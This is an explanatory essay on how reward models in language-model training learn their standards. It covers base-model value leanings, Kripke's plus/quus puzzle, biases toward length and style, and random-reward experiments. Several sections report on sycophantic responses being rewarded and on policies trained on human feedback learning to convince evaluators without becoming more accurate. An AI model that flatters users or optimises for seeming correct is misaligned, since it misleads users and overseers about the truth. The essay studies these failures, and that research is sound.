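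To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "of all time" and "in the world". They then compared the ranks of words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency concerns individual goals and includes words like "success" and "skills", while communion concerns relationships and includes words like "friends" and "love".

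When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, these differences reversed, so it is unlikely that each family scored certain words higher whatever the question. The effect was medium-sized and relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words in the top ten, while the Llama reward models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

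A second dictionary, which covers five kinds of moral concern, gave less consistent results. On questions about the best thing, Llama reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma reward models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference over care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the language models on which the reward models were built. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 nouns as answers. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so these leanings existed before anyone trained a reward model, and apparently before any reward training at all.

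Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. As in direct preference optimisation, the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities shows what reward would turn one into the other. But the ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model is likely to produce. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million has a log ratio of 13.8, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.8. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first score almost to zero and the second to about 0.63.

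On this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished the small Llama model from the small Gemma model. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-trained Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with model size.

### How many labels does it take to remove a leaning?

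The ten reward models differed in their training data and methods as well as in their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used identical settings and data. In one experiment, they trained both on about 77,000 preference pairs for two passes. The gap between the two was widest at the first snapshot, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The labels brought the two closer together, with the Gemma reward model raising its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama one for words like "families".

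In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data made the final gap smaller. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with the others remained even at the largest amount of data. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma. But their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

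All the controlled runs started from models already trained to follow instructions, so they do not isolate the effect of pretraining. The only evidence that the split was already present after pretraining comes from the pretrained versions' probabilities.

A reward model could inherit a leaning from its pretrained model even though its scoring layer is new. By the first snapshot, the reward model had already learned from 16,000 pairs, over 1,000 training steps of 16 pairs each. If Llama and Gemma represent "freedom" and "love" differently, the same labels could raise the scores of different words. Christian and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to future work.

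These experiments show a prior ranking, but not a prior grasp of correctness. There is no established correct answer to whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever, and if there were, at most one of the two model families could be leaning towards it. A prior ranking can also make learning harder. If labellers prefer answers about family and friendship, a reward model that starts out favouring achievement needs more labels to match them. If the reward model and the policy come from the same family, the base model's leaning affects the policy twice, through the reward model's scores and through the penalty for drifting from the base model.

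### Same labels, different base models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of reward models that has questions with right answers, so it can show whether the base model affects accuracy as well as values. On most of the test, a reward model must score the correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting points on the same combination of two preference datasets, about 350,000 pairs in total. The table gives the best result for four of those starting points, in per cent.

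| Starting model | Overall | Factuality | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-trained | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 |

The reward model built on pretrained Qwen scored 7 points higher in maths than the one built on pretrained Llama, although both had learned from the same labels. Instruction training improved the Llama reward model overall but hardly changed its maths score. Like the probing results, this suggests that pretraining supplies some of what a reward model needs to recognise correct maths. The maths section has only 183 questions, so a 7-point difference is about 13 questions and could be partly chance.

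Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base models. They had eight language models respond to 977 prompts, and ranked the responses by each reward model's scores. Llama reward models ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and for Tülu, a family built on Llama. Differences in quality between the eight models could not explain this, because every reward model ranked the same responses. The pattern also held among reward models trained on the same preference data. A reward model can therefore score a response higher for resembling its base model's text, whether or not the response is correct.

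Developers can also give a reward model more to start with by adding a training stage between pretraining and the preference labels. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model that learns first from data without preference labels and then from labelled pairs. Built on an instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it was 11.0 points more accurate on the original RewardBench than a standard reward model that outputs a score, and 5.1 points more accurate than one that generates its verdict as text. These gains suggest that a reward model trained this way would need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, but they do not show how many fewer.

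### Does a language model already contain a reward function?

Li and colleagues make the much stronger claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. They use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to the best possible for that reward. They prove that the numbers a language model computes for each possible next token, before it turns them into probabilities, solve one version of this inference problem.

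The reward for a single token is then

reward = α log(probability of the token) + V(text before it) − V(text after it),

where α is a positive constant and V summarises the numbers the model computes at that point in the text. When the rewards for a whole response are added up, each V in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves

reward for a response = α log(probability of the response) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

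The model names Clinton with probability 0.9 and Bush with probability 0.1, and the logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30. With α at 1, the wrong answer, Clinton, scores 2.20 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means a 90 per cent chance that a person would prefer the Clinton answer, which matches the model's original probability. Direct preference optimisation started both answers at a reward of zero, but Li and colleagues count everything the base model learned from its training text as evidence about reward.

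Whether this is reasonable depends on who wrote the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states the assumption that the training data must be close to the best an expert would produce. This is plausible for carefully chosen answers, but much less so for a large collection of web text that includes the pupil's mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a response that occurs often in the training data will get a higher reward.

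They also prove that the preference probabilities implied by this reward differ from those implied by the true one by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the largest difference between the model's log probabilities and the expert's. If α is 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.5 for a response of 100 tokens. At 200 tokens it reaches 1, the most two probabilities can differ, so the proof guarantees little about long responses unless the model matches the expert extremely closely. Li and colleagues report that in their experiments the reward still outperformed language models used as judges, and could outperform reward models trained on human labels.

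In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that training on a reward of this kind pushed policies towards safe, formulaic text in writing tasks, a tendency they call triviality bias. If a model's reward is the logarithm of its own earlier probabilities, it gets the most reward at each step by choosing the token that was already most probable. In the presidential case, this would push the policy towards naming Clinton every time.

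The reward was still useful. Wang and colleagues first trained a Qwen model on good examples of writing, then used the model's own probabilities as the reward. Its score on a test of long-form writing rose from 83.1 to 84.5, though its score on a test of continuing texts fell from 85.8 to 84.7. In maths, a similar procedure raised a model's average over six tests from 44.1 to 48.9. Such gains do not by themselves show that a reward carries information about correctness, since some models improve at maths even under random rewards. Training first on good examples also makes the assumption about experts more plausible than it is for web text, because people chose what the model should imitate.

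To reduce the bias, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for tokens that had become more probable during training on good examples. This raised the writing score to 86.3 and the maths average to 50.2. The bonus rewards what the model learned from the chosen examples and gives less credit for text it would have produced anyway. It therefore relies on a standard that people supplied after pretraining.

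Pretrained models often discriminate between correct and incorrect answers before any reward, and some contain internal information about correctness that a probe can detect. None of these studies tests normative understanding. A model can give "No" a high probability after a pupil's mistake, then make the same mistake in the next passage because another pupil would. Both responses are right as text predictions. To show normative understanding, the model would have to treat the repeated mistake as its own error.

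## Do reward models learn correctness or something that usually goes with it?

A reward model that scores correct answers above incorrect ones may have learned what makes them correct, or it may have learned something that correct answers usually share, such as length or a confident tone. If both fit every label, the labels cannot show which one the model learned. Philosophers know this problem from an example in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

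Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

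All her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and he lets her cite anything she has ever done or thought. He asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. She might say that she follows a general procedure, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic can suggest that by "count" she has always meant something that matches counting only for small heaps.

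### Three standards, the same labels

Suppose a labeller has chosen A from each of the first three pairs of answers below. She has not yet seen the fourth pair, and she believes the popular story that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The last three columns show which answer each standard favours.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Correct | Looks correct to the labeller | Long and confident |
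|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was US president in 2006? | George W. Bush, who held office from January 2001 to January 2009. | Maybe Bill Clinton? | A | A | A |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, where Parliament has met since 1927. | Sydney, I think. | A | A | A |
| What is 7 × 8? | 56, because 7 × 7 is 49 and another 7 makes 56. | 54? | A | A | A |
| New pair: can people see the Great Wall from the Moon? | Probably not. | Yes, it is the only human structure visible from the Moon. | A | B | B |

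All three standards explain the labels on the first three pairs. On the new pair, "correct" favours A, while looking correct to the labeller and being "long and confident" both favour B. If the labeller were better informed, A would look correct to her, and only "long and confident" would favour B.

More sums would eventually distinguish plus from quus, because a person who answers 125 has not given the quus answer. More labels from this labeller would not help in the same way. If she always chooses the answer that looks correct to her, her labels will always fit "looks correct", even when they are mistakes that count against "correct". Her label on the new pair would teach the reward model the wrong answer about the wall. An accurate answer key would favour A, which is one reason for developers to use labels of right and wrong where they can get them.

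### Why a disposition cannot define the standard

One reply to the sceptic is that the person means addition because she is disposed to give the sum. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. On this view, we can work out what she means from the answers she would give. We could similarly say that a reward model's standard is whatever it would score highly.

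Kripke objects that people have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means a function that leaves out the carrying, and 28 is correct. She could then never make a systematic mistake, because every regular error would become part of what she means. Kripke adds that meaning addition has consequences for what she should say, whereas a disposition concerns only what she will say.

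The same objection applies to a reward model that scores B above A on the question about the wall. If the model's only standard is whatever its scores favour, then B is better by that standard. We would then need a standard from outside the model to call any of its scores a mistake.

The model's score can be judged by several outside standards, which can conflict. The score matches the labeller's verdict, since she would have chosen B. But it conflicts with the facts about the wall, and with her instructions if they told her to prefer accurate answers. The training loss is another standard, but it measures only agreement with her choices on the pairs she has labelled.

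Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, also looks beyond the individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it allows us to say that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours in enough cases. Developers do something similar when they test a reward model on labels they held out of training. But a model that follows "long and confident" can pass such a test if the new pairs resemble the first three rows of the table. And if everyone who supplied the test labels believes the story about the wall, a model that prefers B will also pass on that question.

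### Can a better account of dispositions help?

Some philosophers have tried to define the relevant dispositions more carefully, but a person can only respond to a limited range of numbers, so her dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from addition only beyond that range. Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions extend beyond the cases we can test. A glass would break if something hit it near a distant star, even though it would decay before anyone got it there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass near the star could be exactly as it is now, but a person would need an enormous brain to add enormous numbers. With such a brain she might also beat the world chess champion, but that does not show that she has the potential to beat him now.

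To account for mistakes, Jared Warren counts only the answers that a person gives in normal conditions, when she is clearheaded and nothing interferes with her thinking. He also requires that exceptions become rarer as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone could be clearheaded, mean a function other than addition, and still give the sum every time by mistake. To exclude this case, the definition of normal conditions would have to mention that she means addition, which the proposal was supposed to explain.

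Warren's proposal would help even less with a reward model that favours long answers. The model favours them on ordinary text, with nothing interfering, so an account that takes stable behaviour in normal conditions as the standard would make the preference for length part of that standard.

### Is correctness the more natural standard?

David Lewis answered the sceptic differently. He thought that what people mean depends partly on how they use their words and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are. He considered addition more natural than quus, because addition treats all numbers alike while quus needs a separate clause for large ones. James Shaw defends a related view without Lewis's metaphysics. Shaw holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular way to continue from our clearly good past uses.

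Critics have two main objections to Lewis. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other critics point out that we know what we mean by "plus" without comparing the simplicity of rival hypotheses. The second objection matters less for reward models, because we don't have to suppose that a network knows what its scores mean. Simplicity could just be a cause of what the network learns. If several standards fit the labels, training may produce the one that the network can learn most easily.

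However, the intended standard is the simpler one in Kripke's example, while the wrong standard is simpler in the table. A few lines of code could measure the length of an answer and look for words like "maybe". To judge whether the answers are correct, a system needs to know some history, geography, arithmetic and optics. A network that started with no information about these subjects would learn "long and confident" much more easily than correctness.

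Pretraining can change which standard a reward model learns most easily. Suppose a reward model has two inputs, one that tracks correctness and one that tracks length and confidence. Training adjusts a weight for each, starting from zero. In the first three pairs, the labels favor answer A, which leads answer B by 1 on the correctness input and by 3 on the length input because the pretrained network represents length more strongly. Each label therefore raises the length weight three times as fast as the correctness weight. When A's reward is 3 points higher than B's on those pairs, the correctness weight is 0.3 and the length weight is 0.9.

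On the new pair, A leads by 1 on correctness but trails by 3 on length. A's score minus B's is 0.3 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.4, so the model gives A an 8 per cent chance of being preferred. If the network had instead represented correctness three times as strongly as length, training on the same labels would have put A 2.4 points ahead, with a 92 per cent chance of being preferred.

So even when the labels are identical, what the network represents before its first label can determine which standard it learns, not just how fast it learns. The probing experiments on Huginn suggest that a language model can have internal information about correctness that reward training could use. But the pretraining text also contains the story about the wall and many examples of readers approving of it, so a network might represent "what people would accept" at least as strongly as "correct". Pretraining can also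 give it leanings unrelated to either, such as the ones towards "love" and "freedom".

Researchers can build pairs of answers that the likely standards would rank differently and see which answer the reward model scores higher. They don't have to settle what its scores mean, as Kripke's sceptic would demand. Some strange standard will always fit any finite set of tests, but the tests can rule out the alternatives that matter in practice.

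### What happens when the question is missing?

Labels of right and wrong should make correctness easier to learn, because an answer key does not favour solutions that merely look right. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models that estimate how likely a maths solution is to be correct. It concluded that such models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people overestimate how well the models understand the problem.

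In their main test, a policy wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection with altered input to the reward model. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems. The stronger policy was a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, which wrote 16 solutions per problem. The weaker one was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which wrote eight. Different reward models scored the two policies' solutions.

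| What the reward model saw | Stronger policy | Weaker policy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |

With the stronger policy, deleting the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The reward model may still have chosen different solutions, since two different sets of choices can be equally accurate. Selection with the full input also gained only 2.1 points over no selection, so there was little accuracy to lose.

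The weaker policy gives a better test, since selection raised its accuracy by 10.4 points. Deleting the question removed 3.0 points, nearly 30 per cent of the gain, which is hard to call minimal. Most of the gain remained, perhaps because a written solution usually repeats the quantities it uses, so an arithmetic slip is visible from the solution alone. A solution that misreads the question and then reasons perfectly would be much harder to catch without the question.

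Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones and left the solution unchanged. Of their three changes to the questions, this one moved the scores most, especially on school arithmetic. A reward model that ignored the question would have given the same scores. A good judge of correctness should also change its score, because a solution that starts from 12 eggs is wrong if the number in the question is now 30. The researchers measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so the result does not show that the scores fell when they should have.

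They treat the result of swapping in another problem's question as further evidence that reward models value structure over comprehension. After the swap, selection with the weaker policy did slightly worse than no selection. But a perfect judge of correctness would have done about as badly, because almost every candidate would be a wrong answer to the question the judge was given, leaving it no reason to prefer the solution that was right for the original question.

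A test that deleted all the steps and left only the final answer supports their conclusion better. This changed the scores most. A judge who could solve the problem would need only the question and the answer, so these reward models seem to rely heavily on the steps. The comparison is a little unfair, because bare answers may also have been unlike the solutions in the models' training data.

The results suggest that these reward models check whether the parts of their input, including the question, fit together. In school mathematics, a solution whose steps follow from one another and from the question is usually correct, so the contrast in the paper's title is too sharp. A more decisive test would compare a correct solution with one that uses the right numbers and reads smoothly but applies the wrong method. If the reward model could not tell them apart, it would have learned something that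 matches correctness only in some cases, as quus matches addition.

### Length, flattery and style

Preference labels are consistent with all the standards in the table, and researchers have found that reward models often learn the wrong ones. The evidence is most extensive for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the responses people choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject, which is enough for a reward model to learn length as a sign of quality. Policy training can then greatly amplify a slight tendency in the labels.

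Some of the features that influence reward models' scores can be detected without understanding the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five biases related to style and measures two of them by counting characters and line breaks. It also reports that reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not the responses are helpful.

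Removing the influence of length is harder than detecting it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and score. Both made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences overall, and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favoured the longer response. People sometimes want a longer answer because it contains more of what they asked for. A preference for length is therefore an error if the standard is accuracy, but only sometimes an error if the standard is what people prefer.

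Length can also affect rewards that come from a rubric, or list of criteria, rather than from preference labels, even if none of the criteria mention length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the total weight. Longer responses tended to satisfy more of those criteria, but length had no such connection with criteria that require something to be absent.

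Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or defer to the user whether or not the user is right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts that contained a misconception. For example, a prompt might ask what Bill Clinton did as president in 2006. For each prompt, the researchers compared the average score of 64 sampled responses that went along with the mistake with that of 64 that corrected it. On a substantial share of prompts, the responses that went along with the mistake had the higher average.

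The formula for the best policy shows how much such a gap could matter. Suppose the base model goes along with the mistake 20 per cent of the time, the reward model scores those responses 1 point higher than corrections, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.5. The best policy then multiplies the odds of going along with the mistake by e², or about 7.4, which raises the rate to about 65 per cent.

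Telling the judge which standard to use does not necessarily solve the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judge, Google's Gemma model, compared responses using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each behaviour in a rubric, to show what it rewarded, and the weight for sycophancy was positive. Because the labels did not include reasons, the constitution could influence the reward model only through Gemma's choices.

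The researchers then fitted another version in which desirable behaviours could never lower the score and undesirable ones could never raise it. Penalising sycophancy this way made models less sensitive to users' stated opinions. They also found that a reward model is less able to learn a bias if its rubric leaves out the information the bias depends on. Both methods limit which standards the reward model can learn, much as Lewis used naturalness to limit what a speaker can mean. But here people set the limits, and they had to decide beforehand which behaviours were desirable.

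Other tests separate style from quality, as the last row of the table does. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the better response always has the plainer style, so a reward model that relied on style alone would get every pair wrong. Another of its benchmarks uses pairs in which style conflicts with people's preferences, so it tests agreement with judges more than accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models still have biases, including sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. It reduces some of these biases and warns that training a policy on biased scores can push it towards familiar phrasing and away from quality.

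### When the reward model disagrees with its own labels

A reward model may also fail to match the labels it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model with 435 million parameters from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Its training data included 160,800 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic, in which people chose responses for being helpful and harmless. The reward model gave the higher score to the response people had rejected in 26 per cent of these pairs. The abstract links this figure to parts of the dataset where the human labels differed from a language model's judgements, but the calculation covers the whole dataset.

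The 26 per cent figure measures how often one fairly small reward model disagreed with people's choices about helpfulness and harm, not how often it was wrong about correctness. An earlier version of the model, which had not been trained on this dataset, matched people's choices on 57 per cent of the pairs, and training raised this to 74 per cent. But on 8 per cent of the pairs, the earlier version matched people's choice and the later one did not.

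Whether the reward model was wrong about the 26 per cent depends on how good the labels are. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo assess the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. When it found a difference, it agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs on which both versions of the reward model had agreed with that label, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs on which both had disagreed with it. One explanation is that many of the labels both versions disagreed with were mistaken or arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73 per cent of all pairs, and the researchers often could not tell the responses apart when they read pairs themselves.

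Another explanation is that the two models represent helpfulness in the same mistaken way, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models represent these qualities similarly, but could not examine the pretraining data to find out why.

Revel and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a text affected its score, holding the other features constant. Before the reward model was trained on the dataset, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher. The advantage of eloquent texts fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training on the labels therefore made the reward model favour harmless texts, as its developers wanted, and reduced the influence of eloquence without removing it.

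Tone still affected the reward model's judgments. When a language model reworded a random 1 per cent of the pairs while keeping the meaning, the reward model's agreement with people fell by 3 points. If the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would stop agreeing with the human choice rose by about 13 per cent. This effect is small, but the change in tone should have made no difference to which response was more helpful.

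### Does human feedback teach models to mislead?

A policy trained with a reward model that has learned what looks correct could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues argued that this happens under standard training without anyone intending it. They reported that policies trained on human feedback to answer questions about long stories and write programs became better at convincing human evaluators, but no better at the tasks.

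Critics who read the study's code found a problem with the story task, in which the policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could take about 4,000, and most of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. Without the story, it could not check which answer was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded right. When the critics repeated the training, the policies ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

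The critics then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also used a newer policy that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the earlier fall seems to have also depended on something else, such as the older model or the lack of reasoning.

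The critics reran only one version of the story task and did not repeat Wen and colleagues' tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain a policy with the full descriptions. They accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in systems trained on user feedback. But they dispute how much the experiments reveal about ordinary training on labellers' preferences.

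Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the story from the reward model to simulate realistic supervision, since people with limited time cannot check a long article either. This is a reasonable point about labellers. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers seemed to check for copying instead of accuracy, and the policy trained on their labels learned to copy. But developers can usually give the reward model the whole story, even if labellers only skim it. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim about training in which the source of the reward has no access to the evidence.

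A prior grasp of correctness would not have solved that problem. Even someone who fully understood what makes an answer about a story correct would have had to guess if they had not seen the story.

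## Why can random or wrong rewards improve a language model?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths problems and rewarded its answers at random, as if by coin toss. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. When they instead rewarded answers that matched an answer key, the score rose by 29.1 points.

Rewards assigned by coin toss cannot teach a model which answers are correct. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that, under such rewards, replacing the answer key with any other would not change the probability of any course of training. If the key gave 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, the model would learn the same things. Any gain must therefore come from what the model had already learned, from the training procedure, or from how the researchers measured the score. Some of these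 explanations require no understanding, although the common account is that the model already understood maths and the reward only had to bring this out.

### Comparing answers within a group

Most of these studies use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, each answer receives a reward, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

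advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy answers the question about the president four times, naming Clinton three times and Bush once, and an answer key gives the Bush answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for the Bush answer and about −0.58 for each Clinton answer. If all four answers had named Clinton, every reward would have equalled the average, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

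If a coin toss decides each reward, it may reward a Clinton answer and penalise the Bush answer in one group, then do the opposite in the next. Over many groups, the average advantage of every answer is zero. This holds even if most of the policy's answers are correct because, as Shao and colleagues point out, most of the rewarded answers would then be correct, but so would most of the penalised ones.

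The method also uses clipping, which limits how far each batch of answers can move the policy. With a typical setting, further rewards for a token have no effect once its probability has risen more than 20 per cent above its value at the start of the batch, and further penalties have no effect once it has fallen more than 20 per cent below that value.

### What Shao and colleagues found

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. It initially scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much its score rose under five kinds of reward.

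| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Other models did not respond this way. Two versions of OLMo, a family whose developers publish its training data, improved significantly only with true rewards. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards.

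Random rewards also helped less on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from true ones. On the 2025 edition, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. In the 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

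Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several studies of reward training, including this one, on these grounds. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the study, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3 per cent instead of 49.4. If the scores after training stay the same, the gain from random rewards falls to 6.5 points and the gain from true rewards to 14.2. Random rewards would then have produced less than half the gain from true rewards, down from nearly three-quarters.

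The model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. The 21.4-point gain from random rewards therefore does not necessarily mean that the model learned any mathematics.

### Does clipping strengthen old habits?

Shao and colleagues explain the gain by a bias in clipping. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate it with a token that has a probability of 0.85. Clipping would block rewards for this token only above 1.02, which is 20 per cent higher and impossible for a probability, but it blocks penalties below 0.68. Random rewards and penalties therefore don't cancel, and on average they raise the token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.1, clipping limits changes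 in both directions, blocking rewards above 0.12 and penalties below 0.08.

If this is right, random rewards make a model do more of what it already does most often. Accuracy can then rise only if the model's usual responses are correct more often than its unusual ones.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a habit of this kind. It wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers and predicted the output, although it could not run the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9 per cent were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 per cent.

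To test whether the code itself helped, Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent but lowered the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. This difference might explain why random rewards did not help Llama.

Code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers also withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python", the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500 and shrank on harder tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

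Rewarding a habit can also destroy accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which a checker accepted any answer containing "python", right or wrong. The model trained with it solved 0.6 per cent of simple arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6 per cent for one trained with a sound checker.

The evidence that clipping causes the gain is mixed. In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, the model improved during 650 training steps with clipping but not without it. But their runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved or got worse by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

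Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in these runs. They calculated that the random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping could not provide a useful signal. This calculation is weaker evidence than their repeated runs, because a small push that always goes the same way adds up over time, while random pushes mostly cancel. If the steps were independent, a steady push one-seventeenth as large as the random ones would match their combined effect after about 17², or 289, steps. The repeated runs still leave clipping as, at best, an unreliable cause of the gain.

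### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. A Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters did not make similar gains. These results suggest that the effect can occur outside the Qwen family and does not occur in every Qwen model.

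To explain the pattern, they calculate how much "damage" random rewards do. True rewards would push the policy towards its correct answers. The damage is the size of that push minus the push that the random rewards actually give. If c of the G answers in a group are correct,

average damage = c(G − c)/G.

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so the damage is smaller for a strong model than for a moderately accurate one. Chen and colleagues add that, in strong models, a smaller share of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers.

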